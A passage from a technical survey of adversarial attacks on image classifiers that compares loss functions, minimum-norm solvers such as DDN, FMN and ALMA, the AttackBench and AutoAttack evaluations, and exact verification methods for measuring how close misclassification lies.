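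| Attempt | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Untargeted margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | −0.402 | −0.358 |
| Successful | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | 0.503 | 0.135 |

In the failed attempt, the correct class lost more probability, but that probability was spread over so many wrong classes that none overtook the correct class. The margin and DLR losses have the right sign in both cases.

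With ten classes, if the correct class ranks first, its probability is at least 10%, so the cross-entropy is at most log 10 ≈ 2.30. If another class ranks first, the correct class has a probability of at most 50%, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. A value between these limits can occur whether the attack succeeds or fails. With 1,000 classes, the upper limit rises to 6.91.

If a program keeps the image with the highest loss, as the published pseudocode of APGD does, cross-entropy could lead it to replace the successful image above with the failed one. The program can avoid this by checking the label at every step and storing any misclassified image.

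Liu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that lowering the correct class's probability is the wrong objective. Their attack, SDM, nevertheless begins by doing exactly that. In the later stages, it raises the largest wrong probability P_τ relative to the correct probability P_y. While the attack is still failing, the loss in stage n is

(P_τ − P_y) / (P_τ − P₍ₙ₎ + 10⁻¹⁰)

where P₍ₙ₎ is the n-th largest probability. In stage 2, P₍₂₎ is P_τ itself, so the denominator is constant and the attack simply maximises P_τ − P_y. Stages 3 to 5 also lower the third, fourth and fifth largest probabilities, which leaves more for the strongest wrong class.

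They tested SDM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models with five kinds of adversarial training, giving every attack 1,000 steps. On average, SDM caused an error rate 3.77 points higher than the margin loss did, 2.80 points higher than APGD with cross-entropy and 1.57 points higher than APGD with DLR. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with a method called MART, with an L2 limit of 1.0, PGD with cross-entropy caused an error rate of 59.02%, compared with 48.35% for the margin loss.

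SDM uses a loss based on probabilities, and such losses performed badly in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven losses. But SDM's steps use only the sign of the gradient, and it has no weight c to balance, so a very small gradient does no harm unless it rounds to zero. Rounding to zero is also less likely on adversarially trained models, which tend to be less confident than ordinary ones. SDM's first stage could still fail on an undefended model with large logits.

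### Which loss to use

In a minimum-norm attack, the hinge max(m, 0) is still the natural first choice, because its gradient is zero once the image crosses the decision boundary. If the largest rival logit keeps switching between classes, the Minimal Difference loss is an alternative that has the same zero region and lowers the rival logits together. Cross-entropy needs a more precise search for c and may still miss the nearest adversarial image.

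A hinge on the DLR ratio would also stop at the boundary, and the same c would work at any logit scale. This could save search steps when one program handles many models. The ratio is undefined where the three largest logits are equal, so the program would have to treat that case separately.

The objective in a fixed-budget attack has no term that keeps the image close to the original. A loss that keeps changing the image after it is misclassified therefore does no harm as long as the image stays within the limit, and there is no particular benefit to a loss that is zero at the decision boundary. The search only has to reach a misclassified image within the limit, and no loss is best at this on every model. The margin loss or DLR is a sensible start, preferably run against each target class separately if there are few classes. If there is only time for a short targeted run on a model with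 many classes, the results of Ozbulak and colleagues favour cross-entropy.

Running a second loss is usually worth the extra computation. Against the MMA-trained model, Lin and colleagues found that cross-entropy succeeded on 243 of 10,000 images where the margin loss failed, and the margin loss succeeded on 76 where cross-entropy failed. An evaluation that runs both should count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) instead switches losses within one run. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points compared with the corresponding single-loss attack, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points.

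The margin loss with κ above 0 is the better choice under either formulation for examples meant to fool other models, because its gradient stays at full strength until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ.

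## Later solvers for the same problem, and how to choose one

A full Carlini-Wagner search with 20 values of c can take 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

Much of the outer search over c only shows that a value of c was too small or too large. Later solvers still look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, but without this search. A single run of 100 to 1,000 steps is often enough. Most tests of these solvers are untargeted, so the descriptions below use the correct class y and count any wrong label as a success.

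### Fixing the length of the perturbation

Rony's 2019 attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), removes the distance from the objective. The perturbation has a set L2 norm at each step, and the gradient of the loss determines only its direction. After each step, the attack shrinks the norm by a small percentage if the image is misclassified and increases it otherwise. It then follows the gradient, rescales the perturbation to the new norm and clips the pixels to the valid range. It returns the smallest successful perturbation it found.

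In the earlier example with a margin of 4 − 2s, the minimum distance is 2. Suppose the norm starts at 1, and the attack raises it by 5% after each failure and lowers it by 5% after each success. After 15 increases the norm reaches 2.08 and the attack succeeds. It then fails at 1.975 and succeeds again at 2.074. A 5% decrease followed by a 5% increase multiplies the norm by 0.9975, so the successful values slowly fall, reaching 2.002 after 45 adjustments. The best direction is known from the start in this example, but on a real network the attack has to find it while adjusting the norm.

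The objective has no distance term, so it needs no weight c. If the attack also normalises the gradient, multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change its steps. However, normalising can't recover a direction from a gradient that has rounded to zero.

FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends this idea to L0, L1 and L∞. According to Scionis and colleagues, it shrinks the permitted radius after a success, towards the norm of the best perturbation so far, and enlarges it after a failure. They apply the same rule to APGD and call the result APGDmin.

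APGDmin chooses its first radius by dividing the margin by the fastest rate at which it can fall. This rate depends on the norm. Suppose the margin is 1.4 and its gradient with respect to two pixels is (3, −4):

- For L2, the rate is the Euclidean length of the gradient, 5, so the estimated distance is 0.28.
- For L∞, both pixels can change by the full amount, so the rate is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 0.2.
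- For L1, it is best to change only the second pixel, so the rate is 4 and the distance is 0.35.

### Updating the weight during the run

ALMA, an attack by Rony and colleagues, keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight as the attack runs. It is based on the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained problems. A squared hinge penalty never gives the exact solution because its slope is zero at the decision boundary. ALMA avoids this problem by using a smooth penalty whose slope at the boundary is an adjustable multiplier μ.

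Let h be a quantity that is positive while the attack is failing and negative once it has succeeded. The penalty is

P(h) = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6 if h ≥ 0, and P(h) = μh / (1 − ρh) if h < 0

where ρ controls how quickly the slope changes away from the boundary. The method minimises the distance plus P(h), then replaces μ with the slope of P at the result:

new μ = μ + 2μρh + ρ²h²/2 if h ≥ 0, and new μ = μ / (1 − ρh)² if h < 0

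The multiplier therefore rises after a failure, falls after a success and stays the same when h is zero. The table applies these formulas to the example with h = 4 − 2s, the squared distance, ρ = 1 and an initial μ of 1.

| Round | μ | Distance s | Remaining h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.814 | 0.372 |
| 2 | 1.814 | 1.978 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 1.978 | 1.997 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 1.997 | 1.9997 | 0.0006 |

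The multiplier approaches 2, the Lagrange multiplier found earlier, whereas the squared hinge needed a weight of 100 to reach a distance of 1.995.

The standard method solves a complete minimisation in every round, which Rony and colleagues found too slow for attacks. ALMA instead updates the image and μ together at every step. This makes μ fluctuate, so the attack averages it. In runs of 1,000 steps, the next μ is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the value from the formula. On one MNIST digit, averaging reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, the attack increases ρ by 20% if it has not yet found any adversarial example and h has fallen by less than 5%.

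ALMA sets h to the DLR ratio with its sign reversed, so h is positive while the network classifies the image correctly. The cat picture with logits 10, 6 and 2 has h = 0.5. With μ and ρ both equal to 1, the formula gives 2.125, and averaging moves μ to 1.11. For the altered picture, which the network classifies as a dog, h is −0.05 and μ falls to 0.99. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so the same starting values can be used for models whose logits differ greatly in size.

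Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, ALMA works with any distance that has a usable gradient. Rony and colleagues tested CIEDE2000, a measure of visible colour difference, and LPIPS, which compares the internal features of a neural network. As a baseline, they put each distance into a Carlini-Wagner objective and ran 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c. With CIEDE2000 on ImageNet, ALMA's median distance after 1,000 steps was 0.63, compared with 1.39 for the baseline. With LPIPS, the baseline was better on CIFAR-10 (0.0047 against 0.0060) but worse on ImageNet (0.0207 against 0.0113). Rony and colleagues write that the baseline matches or beats ALMA with LPIPS on both datasets, but their ImageNet figures contradict this.

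PDGD (primal-dual gradient descent) and PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) also adjust the weight μ during the run. Primal-dual methods change the image to lower "distance + μ × h" and change μ to raise it. In the simplest version, each step adds a small multiple of h to μ and keeps μ from falling below zero. In the example, μ rises when s is below 2 and falls when s is above 2, so with small enough steps both μ and s settle at 2.

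PDPGD replaces the gradient of the distance with a proximal step, which can handle norms that have kinks or jumps. The elastic-net attack already uses a proximal step for L1. Scionis and colleagues use PDGD for L2 and PDPGD for all four norms.

### Moving along the boundary, and general-purpose solvers

*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) proposes MarginAttack, which alternates between two moves. The restoration move takes the shortest step towards the decision boundary, computed as if the logit difference were linear. The projection move then brings the image closer to the original while keeping the logit difference roughly constant.

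Suppose the original image is at (0, 0), the boundary is the line u = 1, and a restoration move has ended at (1, 0.5), which is 1.118 from the original. A projection move may slide the image along the boundary to (1, 0.4), reducing the distance to 1.077. Further moves approach (1, 0), the boundary point nearest the original.

Zhang and colleagues prove that MarginAttack converges if it comes close enough to a local minimum and several conditions hold there. For example, the gradient must not vanish, and the logit difference must not curve too strongly in the wrong direction. The proof allows the sudden changes of gradient that ReLUs cause, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack finds the global minimum. Zhang and colleagues report smaller distances than earlier minimum-norm attacks and much shorter running times than the Carlini-Wagner attack.

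PWCF, a method by Liang and colleagues, solves the problem with PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver for constrained optimisation. PWCF first combines the thousands of limits on individual pixels into a few constraints that the solver can handle. It is useful for unusual distance measures that have no specialised attack.

Some problems have constraints other than the pixel range. In credit scoring, for example, the debt-to-income ratio in an altered application must still match the debt and income it lists. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) minimise the L2 distance under such constraints, using an augmented Lagrangian with a separate multiplier for each constraint.

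### How much the newer solvers gain

Rony and colleagues compared L2 attacks on three CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. The distances in the table are geometric means of the models' median distances. The gradient step counts are approximate for attacks that include a search.

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | 7,200 to 8,000 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
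| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 67,000 to 78,000 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DDN | 100 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FMN | 100 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| ALMA | 100 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Targeted APGD with DLR and a search over ε | 5,300 to 6,100 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Running the Carlini-Wagner attack for ten times as many steps did not change its results enough to show an improvement at two decimal places. Its distance is only about 5% above ALMA's on CIFAR-10, but 63% above on ImageNet. ALMA also needed a small fraction of the steps, although this comparison comes from the paper that introduced ALMA.

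On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner had an average success rate of 40% over four models. The average is a geometric mean, which one very low value can pull down sharply, and the attack succeeded on just 3% of images for one model. Even if it had succeeded on every image for the other three, the mean would have been only 42%. DDN and ALMA succeeded on at least 99.8% of images with 1,000 steps, and FMN on 96%.

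### AttackBench: equal limits for every attack

*AttackBench* tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 passes per image, or about 1,000 gradient steps. It wraps the model in a program that counts the passes and stores the closest adversarial example found. When an attack reaches the limit, the program returns zero gradients, so the attack can't improve. For fixed-budget attacks, the search for the smallest successful ε counts toward the same limit.

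The score, called optimality, compares each attack with an imaginary best attack that takes the shortest distance found by any implementation for each image. Let ρ₀ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and let ε₀ be the smallest distance limit at which the best attack fools the model on every image. If A is the area under an attack's curve of robust accuracy from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the best attack, then

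optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

This is equivalent to summing how far below ε₀ the attack got on each correctly classified image, then dividing by the same sum for the best attack. An image on which the attack fails contributes zero.

An attack can score highly despite large errors. Suppose the best distances for three images are 1, 2 and 10, so ε₀ is 10. Another attack finds a distance of 2 for each of the first two images and fails on the third. Its score is (8 + 8 + 0) / (9 + 8 + 0), or 94%, although it doubled one distance and missed one image. It therefore helps to read the success rate alongside the score.

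The table lists the two highest scores for each norm on CIFAR-10 and the highest on ImageNet. σ-zero is a gradient-based attack designed for L0.

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD for L1, 90.9% | APGD |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| L∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD |

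Almost all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its size doesn't determine the step length. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size.

No Carlini-Wagner implementation ranks among the top five attacks for any norm. For L∞, the versions in the ART and AdvLib libraries are among the five worst, with scores of about 62.5%. The L2 results vary more, as these scores for the five CIFAR-10 models show. The five columns on the right are Carlini-Wagner implementations.

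| Model | DDN | ALMA | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 65.3 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.9 | 62.5 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 44.8 |
| Gradient masking | 83.2 | 37.6 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
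| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 | 84.4 |
| Mean | 92.9 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

On each model, the best Carlini-Wagner implementation ranked between 9th and 22nd of 42. *AttackBench* had to shorten the attack drastically, because the original program's defaults allow up to 180,000 passes, 90 times the limit. Even so, three implementations came within three points of DDN on the undefended model and on the model with extra training data. The attack's main weakness at this budget is therefore its unreliability on unusual models. ALMA has the same weakness, leading on one model but scoring 37.6% on another.

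### Faults in the implementations

Some of the differences between columns come from the code. ART's Carlini-Wagner attack computes the gradients of the two logits separately and then subtracts them, although computing the gradient of their difference gives the same result with one backward pass. ART's version therefore took fewer useful steps than other versions before it reached the limit, after about 480 forward and 1,520 backward passes.

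Two versions of APGD also differed on ImageNet for L2, where the one in AdvLib scored 95.9% and the original 36.2%. *AttackBench* notes that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, whereas the original used cross-entropy. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because the original scored about two points higher on CIFAR-10.

The paper counts five programming errors and describes three:

- The original code of one attack, BB, crashes if its starting points don't fool the model on every image.
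- DeepFool in TorchAttacks can fail when it processes several images at once.
- Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can crash during projection.

One published score also looks wrong. On the undefended model, TorchAttacks' L2 version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, and it succeeded on only 5.2% of images, presumably those the model already misclassified. The formula should therefore give a score of about zero, but the table reports 66.2%. This makes the scores of implementations that often fail doubtful, including some of the Carlini-Wagner results for ART and TorchAttacks. The scores of attacks that almost always succeed are easier to trust.

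### Combining solvers

Even the best attack misses some nearby adversarial examples that another attack finds. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced with the DLR loss, runs four attacks in sequence at a fixed ε: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB (a minimum-norm attack that treats the model as locally linear) and Square (a black-box attack). An image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses AutoAttack for its rankings.

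In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed combinations of minimum-norm attacks as an alternative. They tested on 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model and norm. The pool of solvers contained PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, APGDmin, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero, but not the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Each run could take up to 500 steps, or 1,000 passes. The pool also included runs from random starting points and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

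Scionis and colleagues used a greedy procedure to build an ensemble for each norm on 17 of the models. The procedure repeatedly gave more passes to whichever run most improved average optimality per extra pass, until the total reached 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the other 13 models. The AutoAttack averages in the table are calculated from the paper's scores for each model.

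| Ensemble of 12,000 passes on 13 held-out models | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean optimality, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Mean optimality, ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models where the ensemble's optimality is at least as high | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models where the ensemble is at least as strong at the standard ε | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Mean reduction in robust accuracy at the standard ε, in points | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

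The ensemble is clearly stronger for L2. On one ImageNet model, it reduced robust accuracy at the standard ε to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. For L∞, AutoAttack is stronger at the standard ε on eight of the 13 models, but its average lead is only 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000.

Comparing whole curves slightly favours the ensembles over AutoAttack. AutoAttack doesn't report a distance for each image, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and connected the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls steeply and then flattens, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This could matter for L∞, where the difference in optimality is only about 0.3 points.

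The ensembles for L1, L2 and L∞ all keep APGDmin with both cross-entropy and DLR. At 12,000 passes, the L1 ensemble uses 5,000 passes for cross-entropy and 4,000 for DLR. The L2 ensemble uses 1,100 and 1,800, and the L∞ ensemble uses 3,200 and 4,300. This supports the earlier advice to run a second loss.

More than half of the L2 budget goes to PDGD, and a quarter goes to ALMA. The ensemble excludes DDN at every budget, although DDN led the L2 ranking in *AttackBench*. An ensemble benefits from attacks that succeed where its other members fail, and these are not necessarily the attacks with the best individual averages.

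### One distance limit or the whole curve

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest adversarial perturbation of each image and records its size. The fraction of images whose recorded size exceeds ε estimates robust accuracy at ε, so one run gives an estimated curve of robust accuracy against ε. A fixed-budget attack measures one point on this curve, which can be misleading when comparing two models whose curves cross.

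Suppose one model's nearest adversarial examples are at distance 1 for half of the images and distance 5 for the other half, while a second model's are at distance 2.5 for every image. At ε = 2, the first model has a robust accuracy of 50% and the second 100%. At ε = 3, the first still has 50%, but the second has 0%.

Scionis and colleagues found that rankings changed considerably with ε. For L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places over the range they tested. For L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some movement is unavoidable at the ends of the range, where many models have similar accuracy, so small differences can change the order. Scionis and colleagues show only one pair of models whose order under L∞ reversed beyond the standard ε, so the usual L∞ ranking may be more stable than these counts suggest.

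To obtain a single ranking, they divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary best defence, which has the largest distance that any model achieves on each image. The area under a model's curve equals its mean minimum distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. This index is therefore the traditional mean distance, rescaled, and it can also hide the fact that two curves cross. In the example, the first model has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, but much lower accuracy at ε = 2. When an application has a known limit on the attacker's changes, the relevant measure is the accuracy at that limit.

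Fixed-budget evaluation is simpler and usually needs less computation when only one ε matters. AutoAttack has no settings to choose, and its results are directly comparable with those on RobustBench. The number of passes it needs depends on the model. The published figures fit an estimate of about 200 passes for an image on which the attack succeeds and 9,800 for one on which all four attacks fail. By this estimate, a model with 70% robust accuracy would need about 6,900 passes per image on average, compared with 12,000 for the largest ensemble.

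AutoAttack takes more compute when the goal is a whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Running it at the nine values of ε where robust accuracy is 90%, 80% and so on down to 10% would take about 45,000 passes per image, by the same estimate.

AutoAttack also includes a black-box attack, while every solver in Scionis and colleagues' pool needs gradients. They acknowledge that their ensembles can't properly evaluate defences that hide gradients or contain non-differentiable steps.

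### Which solver to use

The norm narrows the choice most. These suggestions combine the rankings in *AttackBench* with the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues.

| Norm | About 1,000 steps per image | Several thousand steps per image |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | σ-zero with restarts and targeted runs, plus PDPGD |
| L1 | PDPGD | APGDmin with both losses and restarts, plus PDPGD |
| L2 | DDN | PDGD, ALMA, and APGDmin with both losses |
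| L∞ | APGD with a search over ε | APGDmin with both losses, PDPGD, and one run of FMN |

DDN is a reasonable choice for L2 if there is only time for 100 steps. In tests by Rony and colleagues, it succeeded on 98.5% of MNIST images in that many steps, compared with 71% for FMN. ALMA found shorter perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the same number of steps, but its results in *AttackBench* are less consistent.

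The purpose of the search may be more important than these rankings:

- **Comparing a model with published defences:** run AutoAttack at the leaderboard's ε.
- **Measuring how far away misclassification is:** run at least two different minimum-norm solvers and keep the shorter successful perturbation for each image.
- **Reaching a particular class:** use the targeted version of a solver and check that the result has the required label. *AttackBench* ran its attacks with an untargeted goal, and Scionis and colleagues accepted any wrong label even when they aimed at a class, so neither ranking measures this task.
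- **Making examples that transfer to other models:** use the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ above 0.
- **Using an unusual distance:** start with ALMA, or with PWCF if there are additional constraints.
- **Reproducing an older result:** use the Carlini-Wagner attack with the original number of steps and values of c, not a library's defaults.

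## Checking that the distance found can be trusted

The distance found by a successful search is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and the gap between the two is usually unknown. Three studies have computed exact minima for small networks: *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017), *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) and *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023).

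### How to compute an exact minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, a program that proves statements about ReLU networks. Given a distance δ, it either finds an adversarial example within δ of the original image or proves that none exists. They started from a Carlini-Wagner adversarial example and repeatedly halved the range that had to contain the minimum distance, stopping when it was narrower than 0.001. If the attack's distance is 0.042, the range starts as 0 to 0.042 and this takes six tests.

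Tjeng and colleagues turn the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z is known to lie between l = −2 and u = 3. The program describes the ReLU with a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. Once every a is fixed, the network is linear and the nearest adversarial example is easy to find. Each ReLU doubles the number of combinations of a values, but a ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative needs no a, and the solver can rule out many combinations together.

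### How far above the minimum the attacks land

| Study | Networks | Images | Norm and goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Katz and colleagues | one design with about 20,000 weights | 10 from MNIST, 9 targets each | L∞, targeted | exact search improves on Carlini-Wagner by 11.6% |
| Tjeng and colleagues | two or three hidden layers of 20 units | 100 from MNIST | L∞, targeted | no attack tested; best proven lower bound is under half the minimum |
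| Marro and Lombardi | 18 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters | 2,241 from MNIST, 2,269 from CIFAR-10 | L∞, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner is 17.5% (MNIST) and 10.7% (CIFAR-10) above the minimum |

The 11.6% comes from the 38 of 90 searches that Reluplex finished on the ordinary network. If it is a reduction relative to the attack's distance, the attack was about 13% above the minimum, which matches the highest figure in the paper's conclusion. The finished searches were also the easier ones, with a mean attack distance of 0.042, compared with about 0.078 for the other 52.

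Carlini, Katz and colleagues found many cases where the error was larger than average, with the exact distance 30% or 40% below the attack's. Errors also clustered by image. For one picture of a 9 on an adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% lower, depending on the target. In the worst cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example. A small step towards that example corrected the search's direction, but random steps hardly helped. Several random restarts can therefore give similar distances that are all much too large.

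Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on every image, including plain uniform noise, and compared the distances they found with the exact minima from the program of Tjeng and colleagues. The table shows how far the mean distance was above the minimum, averaged over nine networks per dataset. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
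|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| Shortest result of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No single attack was best on both datasets. Keeping the shortest distance that any attack found for each image reduced the error to between a fifth and a quarter of the Carlini-Wagner error. Even an attack with a poor average can help, since leaving out Brendel-Bethge would have raised the combined error on MNIST from 4.1% to 6.8%.

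The Carlini-Wagner error also depended on the settings, rising to 22.6% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10 with 100 iterations and coarser steps in the threshold τ.

Upper bounds can still be good enough for comparing models. On 35 searches that Reluplex finished for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, the mean exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165 with adversarial training, a factor of about 4.2. The attack's mean distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. However, adversarial training reduced the exact distance in seven of the 35 cases.

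### What a fixed distance limit can miss

Tjeng and colleagues also checked PGD, a fixed-budget attack, on the full MNIST test set. They used four convolutional networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs and trained for a different L∞ limit. For every image, their solver either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

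| Limit ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD rarely failed when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance to the nearest one approached the limit ε. When that distance is just below ε, few starting points within the limit lead to an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the limit, so that it looks robust to PGD.

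### Why these percentages don't transfer to large models

The evidence doesn't support subtracting 10% or 15% from every Carlini-Wagner distance. The CIFAR-10 networks that Marro and Lombardi tested classified only 32% to 56% of test images correctly, far below the accuracy of practical models. The averages also exclude images that the solver could not finish, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. For one CIFAR-10 network, the solver finished only 56% of the images. None of the three studies measured the gap for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

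The combined error of the seven attacks was also larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training in all six network designs. In one design, it rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. To account for such errors, Marro and Lombardi fitted a correction for one adversarially trained MNIST network. The correction should have exceeded the true distance for 99% of images, but it did so for only about 90% of the images left out of the fit.

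The gap can be much larger on ImageNet. In Rony and colleagues' tests, the typical Carlini-Wagner distance was 63% above ALMA's, so it was at least 63% above the typical minimum.

Exact computation is unlikely to settle the question for large models soon. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case quickly. Their experiments on small networks still took about 45,000 processor-core hours. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes exact verification as feasible for simple tasks and networks, such as those in aircraft control systems.

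Exact minima on small networks are still useful for testing an attack program. Marro and Lombardi published theirs as a dataset called UG100, so a user can run a new implementation on the same images and measure how far its distances exceed the exact minima. A large gap would reveal a problem before anyone used the program on a model whose minimum distances are unknown.

### A lower bound brackets the answer

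If someone has proved that the label cannot change within a radius r, and an attack finds an adversarial example at distance d, the true minimum distance lies between r and d. If d = 0.5, the distance found is at most 25% above the minimum when r = 0.4, but could be up to five times the minimum when r = 0.1.

Both bounds must refer to the same model, image and norm. A proof that no wrong label occurs within distance r also gives a lower bound of r for every target class. But the distance found by an untargeted attack is not necessarily an upper bound for a chosen target, because the attack may have reached a different class.

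*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) distinguishes three main ways to obtain a lower bound:

- Formal verification calculates which outputs are possible for all images within a radius.
- Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change. If the correct class leads by 4 and no rival can close the gap faster than 10 per unit of distance, the label is safe within 0.4.
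- Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image with added noise and combines the answers. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the smoothed classifier, so the attack has to target that classifier as well.

Fast verification methods often give loose bounds because they ignore relationships between units. Suppose two hidden units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats each unit separately and so allows any difference between −1 and 1. Such errors grow through the layers.

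This explains why the best L∞ lower bound in the tests by Tjeng and colleagues was less than half the true minimum. Even if an attack had found that minimum, a bracket between the bound and the attack's distance couldn't have ruled out that the distance was more than twice the minimum. A wide bracket therefore doesn't prove that the attack is poor.

More recent comparisons also find wide gaps, though they measure somewhat different things. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compared proven radii with radii found by PGD on an MNIST rotation task, in which the network predicts a number instead of a class. The PGD radius was on average 3.4 times the proven one for 82 images, excluding another 18 for which PGD reached its search limit. For randomised smoothing, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a notable gap between proven robustness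 and robustness measured by attacks.

*E-Globe* (2026) compares bounds at a fixed radius instead of distances. On ten MNIST images, fast verification methods had relative errors of up to 9.69 times at an L∞ radius of 0.1, but much smaller errors at 0.01. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, PGD's bounds often missed the best value by more than 0.2, while a method based on nonlinear optimisation stayed within 0.005. Weak attacks and loose proofs can therefore both widen a bracket.

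An exact solver that runs out of time can still bound the minimum adversarial distance from both sides. In the Reluplex search, the largest distance proved safe is a lower bound, and the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far is an upper bound. However, *SoK* reports that floating-point rounding can invalidate the proofs of some exact verifiers, and an attacker can exploit this to fool them.

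### Signs that a search has failed

For most models, no useful lower bound is available, so evidence that the distance found can be trusted has to come from the search itself. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents six automatic checks for failures in gradient-based attacks. The paper tests them on seven defences, most of which had published evaluations known to be wrong, using 100 images for each. Robust accuracy was 32% to 95% under the original attacks and 0% to 9% after repairs based on the checks.

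Pintor and colleagues apply the checks in a fixed order, because some faults make the later ones pointless:

1. On about ten images, check whether the gradient is zero or cannot be computed.
2. On the same images, make 100 tiny random changes, with an L2 length of at most 0.001. If the loss changes by 10% or more on average, the gradient is probably too noisy to follow.
3. Run the attack and check whether it passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image that isn't adversarial.
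4. Check whether the lowest loss so far was still falling near the end. They use a threshold of 1% of its total fall, measured over the last ten steps.
5. If the attack used a substitute model, check whether its adversarial examples also fool the real one.
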